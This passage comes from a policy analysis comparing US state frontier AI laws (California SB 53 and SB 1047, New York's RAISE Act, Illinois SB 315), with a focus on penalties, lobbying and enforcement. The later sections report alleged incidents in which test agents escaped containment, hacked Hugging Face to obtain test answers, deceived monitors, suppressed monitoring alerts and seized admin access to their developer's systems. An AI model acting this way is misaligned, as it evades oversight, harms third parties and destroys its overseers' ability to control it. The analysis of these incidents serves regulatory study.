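For serious violations, the comparison reverses. For a company with annual revenue of just over $500 million and a model trained using $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, or 2 and 6 per cent of revenue. The attorney general would need to prove ten separate violations of SB 53 to reach $10 million, and the statute does not explain how to count violations that continue for weeks.

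The difference between the two bills' fines grows with the size of the company. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million, while SB 53's is still $1 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under eleven minutes. The fine alone can't deter a company of that size from a profitable violation, although a public lawsuit by the state might.

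The cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which the committee listed in September, affected fewer cases than it might seem to. The July text reserved the $10 million fine for companies that repeatedly and knowingly put lives at risk or created a catastrophic risk. It would have capped the fine for a knowing violation that endangered nobody at $100,000, and the final law raised that cap to $1 million.

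### The companies' positions and Newsom's signature

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in a letter that praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law but stressed that they wanted federal preemption to prevent a patchwork of state rules. This was a change for OpenAI, which in 2024 had asked Wiener to leave frontier models to Congress.

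Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that the bill concentrated on large companies, although small ones such as DeepSeek could build risky models, and they quoted the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. The objection identifies a real gap, but it is odd coming from opponents of SB 1047, because startups had complained that SB 1047 would eventually reach them.

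The Senate had passed an early version 37 to 0 in May, before the Assembly added the disclosure duties. The Assembly approved the final text on September 12 with 59 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That was 11 more than SB 1047 had received. The Senate accepted the final text 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He had good reason to treat it differently from SB 1047, because Wiener's new bill cited the governor's own experts. His veto message for SB 1047 had also left room for California to act alone, and by September 2025 Congress had still not regulated frontier models.

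These reasons do not fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The new evidence of danger was also a reason to require more of developers, yet SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. It had no ban on release, no duty of reasonable care and no audits, and the leading developers either supported it or found it tolerable. The evidence and the content of the bill changed in the same year, so we cannot be certain which persuaded him. The easing of the duties seems the more important change, because it removed what the companies had fought hardest in 2024.

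### Whether a company's own rules can constrain it

Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, which raises a fair question about what the law constrains. Anthropic argued that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

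SB 53 makes such cuts harder. If a large developer ignores its framework, the attorney general can sue, and falsely claiming to have followed it is a second violation. If the developer weakens the framework, it must publish the change and the reason for it. Publicity may also reduce the pressure to cut corners, since a company that can see its rivals keeping their safeguards has less reason to abandon its own. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that disclosure, combined with outside verification, would start such a "race to the top".

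Under SB 53, each company decides what to promise, so it can comply fully while committing to as little as Coggins and colleagues found in OpenAI's 2025 safety policy. The law may reward vagueness, because the attorney general can more easily prove that a company broke a specific commitment. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and it added audits to the bill. These would have addressed vagueness directly, since auditors had to report any part of a protocol too unclear to test. The audits were later removed, and with them much of the law's means of verifying what companies say.

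A company can also change its promises. Under SB 53, Akash Wasil's Company A, whose rival is two months behind, could weaken its framework, release the model and publish the revised framework up to 30 days after changing it. It would have to justify the change, but the law doesn't say what counts as a good justification, and fear of a competitor might be enough. The company would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, but it would not have to hold the model back.

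The critics are therefore right about the framework. SB 53 can hold a company to its current policy but cannot stop it from adopting a worse one. How much the required disclosure restrains a company depends on whether its customers, employees and investors object. The incident-reporting deadlines, the ban on false statements and the whistleblower protections are firmer because companies cannot rewrite them. These binding rules make it harder for a large developer to hide a danger, but they do not require the developer to reduce it.

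## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

When Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace it with a law much closer to SB 53. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

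### What the legislature passed in June 2025

The version that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. Before deploying a model, a company had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

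The company could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The ban also covered the company's own use of the model, except for purposes such as development and testing.

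The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could have asked a court to order compliance. Unlike those in SB 1047, the bill's fines were not limited to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so a company could have faced the full fine just for failing to publish its protocol.

The bill also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if the computing power to make it cost more than $5 million. But a company had no duties under the bill until it had spent $100 million on frontier models in total, so the clause would mainly have affected small models from large companies. A newcomer that cheaply distilled a rival's model would have been exempt.

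The sponsors' June 3 draft, on the New York State Senate website, required yearly independent audits and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who warned of a serious danger, even if their company had broken no law. It also required some developers to have a safety protocol before training began. The June 9 version contained none of these provisions, and both houses passed it on June 12, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). New York thus dropped audits from its bill before California did.

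In a statement that day, Gounardes (2025) compared powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison is a little generous to the bill, because car safety rules tell manufacturers what to install, while the RAISE Act did not say which safeguards were appropriate or how much risk was unreasonable. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion. Judges would have made the final decision, but unlike SB 1047, the RAISE Act gave them no list of factors to consider.

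### Hochul's bargain

The legislature did not send Hochul the bill until December 9, which left almost six months for negotiation. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that technology companies lobbied against the bill and Hochul proposed changes to scale it back. She signed the original text on December 19, and legislators promised to pass her changes the following year. New York governors often make such deals, and the bills that make the agreed changes are called chapter amendments.

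Newsom could only sign or veto SB 1047 as it stood, whereas Hochul could negotiate changes to the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. The threat of a veto gave her most of the bargaining power, but the negotiations also produced a law, which might not have happened if she could only sign or veto the bill.

Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That was a fair criticism of the term "unreasonable risk", but legislators could have defined it or let a regulator do so. Instead, the amendments deleted the ban. Hochul signed the bill eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, when matching California's text also made the law harder to attack as part of a patchwork.

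The Senate passed the amending bill 58 to 1 on January 28, 2026, the Assembly followed on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The original act was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law. Its ban on dangerous releases therefore appears to have been formally in force for the eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. No attempt to enforce it is publicly known.

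*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the original provisions and replaced them with new ones. The table shows the two texts side by side.

| Subject | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some distilled models | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
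| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Safety document | Protocol, with the full text open to the state on request | Framework on ten subjects, with a duty to comply; company keeps the full text for five years |
| Standard of safety | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | None beyond the company's own framework |
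| Release | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Internal use | Same ban, with exceptions such as testing | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt | Within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency; three of four kinds require harm |
| Registration | None | Required of large developers, with renewal at least every two years |
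| Supervisor | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Court orders | Attorney general could seek them | No express power |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Ninety days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

Some of the changes made the law stricter. It now covers smaller disasters and requires all frontier developers, not just large ones, to report critical safety incidents. The registration system and the rulemaking power are also new. But under the revenue test, a well-funded start-up with an expensive model and no product has only the lighter duties. It would have had the full set under the original test.

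The most important change is the loss of the release ban. The June text would have barred a company in Company A's position from releasing a model it had not learned to control, if the danger was serious enough, however close its rival was. The amended text allows the release as long as the company has followed its framework or revised it.

### The law that takes effect on January 1, 2027

Most of the amended act matches SB 53. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company can therefore use much the same paperwork in both states.

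New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* suggests that companies may design their procedures around the shorter deadline, which would also speed up reports elsewhere.

The shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition, which New York copied from California and which leaves out most events that have not yet hurt anyone. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026, most of them running on an unreleased research model, got onto the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Under the June 2025 text, OpenAI would probably have had to report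 this within three days, because models had acted on their own and controls had failed in a way that pointed to greater danger. Under the amended text, it would have to report such an event only if someone had been hurt, or if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

To learn about dangers inside a company, the state will depend more on the confidential summaries that large developers must submit about internal use. These are due every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. Narayan proposes that New York share such reports with other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The act partly supports this idea, because it lets the office pass reports to "other governmental entities" and exempts the reports from public-records requests. States without a frontier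 law would gain the most, since they have no reports of their own.

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act requires large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must name the developer's contacts and main owners, meaning anyone with 5 per cent or more of a private company or 50 per cent or more of a public one. This requires much less than the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. The developer does not have to show that its model is safe, and the act gives the office no express power to reject a complete statement because it objects to the model.

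The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid costs. That would matter little to a company with $500 million in revenue. The published list of registrants may do more to get companies to register, because anyone will be able to see which ones accept that the law covers them.

The act differs most from California's law in giving the office power to make rules. The office can write regulations to implement the act and can consider further reporting or publication duties, such as making companies send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. It could close some of the gaps in disclosure without waiting for the legislature. It probably could not restore the ban on dangerous releases, because its extra powers concern information. For the same reason, it may be unable to require a "kill switch", which Hochul said in September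 2026 the state could investigate.

The office may also accept a federal reporting system in place of New York's if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. A company that chose the federal system would still have to send New York copies of its federal incident reports. Congress could easily reduce duplication this way without displacing the state law, but no suitable federal system exists yet.

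The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, whereas SB 53 gives special protection to some safety staff. Employees in New York must rely on the state's general labor law, which protects people who report violations of law or substantial dangers to public safety.

### Who will enforce it

The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has long experience of examining companies. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that DIGIT replaces the attorney general as the recipient of developers' reports.

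On September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, would be its deputy director, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Gilman's background suits a law about documents and deadlines, but the office will also need people who can judge risk assessments. Developers must pay for the office's work, so it depends less on the annual state budget than California's enforcers do.

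The registration portal opened on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will pursue violations. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and was still hiring the rest of the staff.

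Frontier models will be only part of the unit's work. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) also lists privacy, digital scams, chatbots that talk to suicidal users, features that could harm children, and intimate images made with AI. RAISE Act cases could get less attention when staff are short, because these other subjects produce identifiable victims and steady complaints, while a missing paragraph in a safety framework does not.

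New York Attorney General Letitia James can sue a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these fines do not apply to them.

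Although the amended act removed the express power to seek court orders, it left existing remedies in place. An older New York statute lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, and she could try to use it against a developer that kept ignoring its framework. A court order would worry a large company far more than a $3 million fine. However, no court has considered whether the statute can be used this way.

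New York has prepared for enforcement more visibly than most states do for a new technology law. It already has a regulator, a dedicated legal unit and a working portal, though no duty applies yet. It has also been slow. If Hochul had signed the original bill soon after it passed, its duties would have applied from the autumn of 2025. The bargain delayed them by more than a year, and developers released several generations of models in that time.

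### Illinois and the states that have not followed

Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. It takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), so it too has no enforcement record. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* groups it with the California and New York statutes, and CSIS considers it part of an emerging consensus on the duty to implement and publish a safety framework.

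The Illinois law therefore extends an existing model of regulation to a third state without adding a new kind of duty to restrain developers. A third state still has some value. If a court struck down one law or a governor stopped enforcing it, the other two would remain, and a company that misled the public about its safety practices could face three attorneys general. But a federal statute preempting this kind of law could displace all three.

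California and New York differ mainly in how they supervise companies:

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Large developers |
| Power to add reporting duties | Mostly left to the legislature | New office can make rules |
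| Special whistleblower protection | Some safety staff | None |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Bills elsewhere have made less progress. In Michigan, Republican State Representative Sarah Lightner introduced a frontier transparency bill in mid-2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS also lists a Massachusetts bill. The American Enterprise Institute counted three states that had enacted such laws by October 2026, and neither Michigan nor Massachusetts was among them. Lightner's bill is evidence that such bills can attract Republican sponsors, but Democrats hold the governorship and both houses of the legislature in all three states that have enacted laws.

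### Campaign money and Alex Bores

Technology investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in pledges. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The group supports a single national framework for AI in place of separate state laws, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year.

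In November 2025 the group named Bores as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for an open US House seat in Manhattan, and the winner of that primary was almost certain to win the general election. By February 2026 the group had spent more than $1 million against him. In its advertisements, it attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use, and said little about the RAISE Act. This suggests that the group did not expect Democratic voters to dislike a candidate for regulating AI.

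On the other side, two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, had founded Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, and an affiliated committee spent $450,000 supporting Bores that month. Anthropic's contribution suggests the industry was divided over regulation, though Leading the Future had far more to spend. Meta set up its own political committees and planned to spend about $65 million, mainly on state elections.

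The spending against Bores cannot explain most of what happened to his bill. Companies had been lobbying Hochul for months before Leading the Future named him as a target, and she signed the amendments in March, before the June primary. The spending was more likely meant to warn other legislators that sponsoring a frontier bill could bring a million-dollar campaign against them. Illinois still enacted SB 315, and Bores made the attacks part of his own campaign.

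## The first year of SB 53 in force: compliance, alleged breaches and a lawsuit

SB 53 was the only state frontier law in force in 2026, apart from the eight days in March when New York's original act was formally law. Nearly all the evidence on whether officials enforce such laws therefore comes from California. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known to have been imposed in its first eleven months. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but under much older laws.

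### What OpenAI promised in May

Since January 1, 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Anthropic published one in December 2025. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Until then, OpenAI's main public safety policy was its Preparedness Framework. Coggins and colleagues had criticized the 2025 version of that policy for not requiring any risk evaluations.

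In the May document, OpenAI said it would assess every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. It promised to place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger and to apply the safeguards for that tier. These commitments are more specific than anything SB 53 requires, and they are easy to check if the company publishes the tiers.

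No known study grades what all the covered companies have published under SB 53, the way Wang and colleagues graded the 2023 White House commitments. Most of what the public knows about compliance comes from one watchdog group's complaints about one company. The absence of similar complaints against Google or Meta may mean that they complied, or that nobody looked as closely.

### The Midas Project's allegations

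The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", a level at which its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI read the wording as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was confident it complied with SB 53. The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

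The February dispute illustrates a problem with letting companies write their own rules. A developer that drafts an ambiguous promise can later choose the reading that suits it, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the other reading is correct. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He told Fortune that a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

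In September the group made a second accusation, which depends much less on interpretation. It alleged that OpenAI broke the law at least three times, by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning them any of the promised risk tiers. Forlini reports that the models' system cards have no sections on the four dangers and do not mention the tiers.

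OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk, "critical", which means a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. The company described the framework as the foundation of its approach and said the May document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

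That answer explains how the two documents relate but not what happened to the tiers. OpenAI could argue that it assigned them privately, but that would raise a difficulty, because SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the results of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. OpenAI could also argue that a rating under the older policy serves the same purpose, but this fails for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not cover, according to the Midas Project. The accusation looks strong on the public evidence, but it comes from a campaigning group, and neither a court nor the attorney general has publicly endorsed it.

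The potential fine is small. At $1 million per violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier separately, for twelve violations. The statute does not specify which count is right.

A public ruling might matter more than the money. If the May framework binds OpenAI, the company must either assign the tiers or publish a weaker framework and justify the change. If the framework isn't binding, companies could publish one policy for regulators and follow another, leaving the duty to comply with little force.

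### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a research environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Hundreds of AI agents running on the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that there were about 700 agents and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models, data or applications.

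OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. Pho reports that the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under the statute, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm, but nobody was hurt, and access to five datasets falls far short of a catastrophe.

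Only deception by the model might have led the state to a different answer, because deception can be reportable even if nobody is harmed. Escaping from a test environment through a software flaw is not necessarily deception. But Bonta later alleged that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If he could prove that about the July agents, and show that their deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, OpenAI arguably should have reported the incident. The exception for deliberately provoked deception might not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking.

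An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the break-in more simply, because until September 2025 the bill's definition of loss of control included cases that damaged property. OpenAI could still have disputed whether copying data counts as damaging property. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier, broader SB 1047, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047.

Similar incidents kept coming to light. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to restrict further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several cases. AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall on Georgia vote counts.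 None of these events is known to have injured anyone. The companies would not have had to report any of them to California unless the agents also deceived their developers in the way the law describes.

### The same event under SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The first step under SB 1047 would have been to decide whether the bill covered the models. OpenAI's most advanced experimental models of 2026 probably exceeded both the bill's compute threshold and its cost minimum, and the duty to report did not depend on whether the developer had released the model.

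The event then had to fit one of SB 1047's four categories. The break-in fits two of them, because the agents acted without being asked and the controls meant to contain them failed. The event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A group of agents that attacks a company for more than two days without instructions could also attack a power company. OpenAI could have pointed out that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure and that the damage was modest, but the requirement concerns the risk of future harm. A court would very probably have found that OpenAI had to report the event.

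OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident, starting no later than the day Hugging Face contacted it. Good reason to suspect an incident was enough to start the period, so it might have begun earlier. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack. Any earlier escapes might also have been reportable incidents.

The table adds SB 53 and both versions of New York's RAISE Act.

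| Law | Would OpenAI have to report the break-in? | Deadline | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Very probably | 72 hours after learning of it or having good reason to suspect it | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | 15 days for incidents that qualify | In force |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Probably | 72 hours | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Only if someone was hurt or the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes | 72 hours for incidents that qualify | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

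A stricter rule might not have made the Hugging Face attack public much sooner, because OpenAI announced it voluntarily and Hugging Face already knew. It would have mattered more for incidents that no outsider noticed. According to Xinhua's account of the state's complaint, OpenAI later told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may not have raised the risk of a critical harm. But under SB 1047, OpenAI would have had three days to assess whether each one did, and it would have broken the law by not reporting any that did.

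SB 1047's ban on dangerous models would not have stopped the test, because the ban exempted training and evaluation. The bill would also have required developers to secure their models and be able to shut them down, which might have made the test safer.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, a month after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had opposed the original bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against it, while Brookings said OpenAI did not oppose it but preferred a federal standard.

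OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models while companies are still training or evaluating them. Developers would have to monitor the models for serious incidents and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

That definition fits the Hugging Face attack closely. It would improve on SB 53 in one respect, because a developer would have to look for problems before anyone was hurt. But it would leave out some of the other known incidents. It would not cover a false report to the police, which does not compromise anyone's confidential information. It also would not cover an attack on the developer itself. Bonta alleges that groups of OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level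 access to critical systems. An agent that can take over the systems its developer uses to supervise it may be more dangerous than one that copies a stranger's files.

The request also raised suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules its rivals could not afford. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work", cost a great deal and greatly delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies may be able to absorb such costs when competitors cannot. Critics had said much the same about Altman's licensing proposal in 2023. The objection is weaker if the legislature applies the new duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as it did with most of SB 53, because the rivals paying would then mostly be Anthropic, Google and Meta.

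A better reason for caution is that OpenAI asked only ten days before the California legislature's August 31 deadline for passing bills. Legislators could have met the deadline only by rewriting a bill that was already close to passage, and a proposal that companies, safety groups and the governor's office all cared about was unlikely to get through so quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the reporting of serious incidents among the subjects on which California still needs to do more.

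Even so, the request is important evidence of what industry will accept. In 2025 legislators had narrowed SB 53's incident definitions to satisfy opponents. Less than a year later OpenAI, one of the companies those definitions cover, asked for a duty that began before release and did not depend on injury. The attack had taught OpenAI something, but it had also changed the company's interests, because OpenAI now had to build expensive safeguards anyway and would benefit if its competitors had to build them too.

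### The investigation and the lawsuit

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and on September 30 he subpoenaed OpenAI for information. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

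California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena and just under four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, its commercial arm. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when experimenting with its models, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and supervised them too little. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

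Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, already public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI did tell his office about the more than 80 losses of control. His power to investigate therefore produced a figure that SB 53's reporting rules had not, though he says he had to press for information and still got too little.

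#### The laws behind the case

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The opening paragraphs do not cite SB 53 either, even where Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which SB 53 forbids if the policies are part of the company's framework. Neither Xinhua's report nor *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions an SB 53 claim.

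SB 53 could still play a part in the suit. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and California courts let plaintiffs base an "unlawful" claim on a breach of another statute. Bonta could therefore argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful practice. But he could win on misleading statements or public nuisance without proving any breach of SB 53, so the suit may not test SB 53 itself.

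The older laws are useful to Bonta because both allow court orders, whereas SB 53 gives the attorney general no express power to ask a court to change a developer's safety practices. He wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. Such an order could cover how OpenAI runs its tests, which SB 53 leaves to the company.

He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be at most $400,000. Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson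 under the same law and a related one, after the trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each of a large number of marketing communications.

The nuisance claim is less predictable. A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that people who depend on internet-connected computers should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. California courts have sometimes applied public nuisance law to dangerous products. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order making former lead paint manufacturers pay to remove the hazard from older homes, but in 2021 a trial judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid makers. No court has decided whether testing an AI model can be a public nuisance. The claim that OpenAI misled its customers is more conventional, though Bonta must still show that the company's specific statements were likely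 to deceive.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general. In an August 26 report, OpenAI had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

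The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta had breakouts of their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is common practice, a rule for the whole industry would be fairer than a suit against one firm.

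But common practice can still be careless, and it is no defense to a charge of deceiving the public or withholding records. OpenAI's new measures have not ended the problem either. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta cites this in the complaint, along with a later OpenAI study which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

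These are still allegations, and a court may take years to decide whether they are true. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes a case that seeks changes to OpenAI's practices as well as money, and such cases often settle. A settlement could bind OpenAI to specific, court-enforceable testing rules without new legislation, but those rules would not apply to Google or Anthropic, so OpenAI alone would bear the burden of extra caution.

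### Who checks what the companies say

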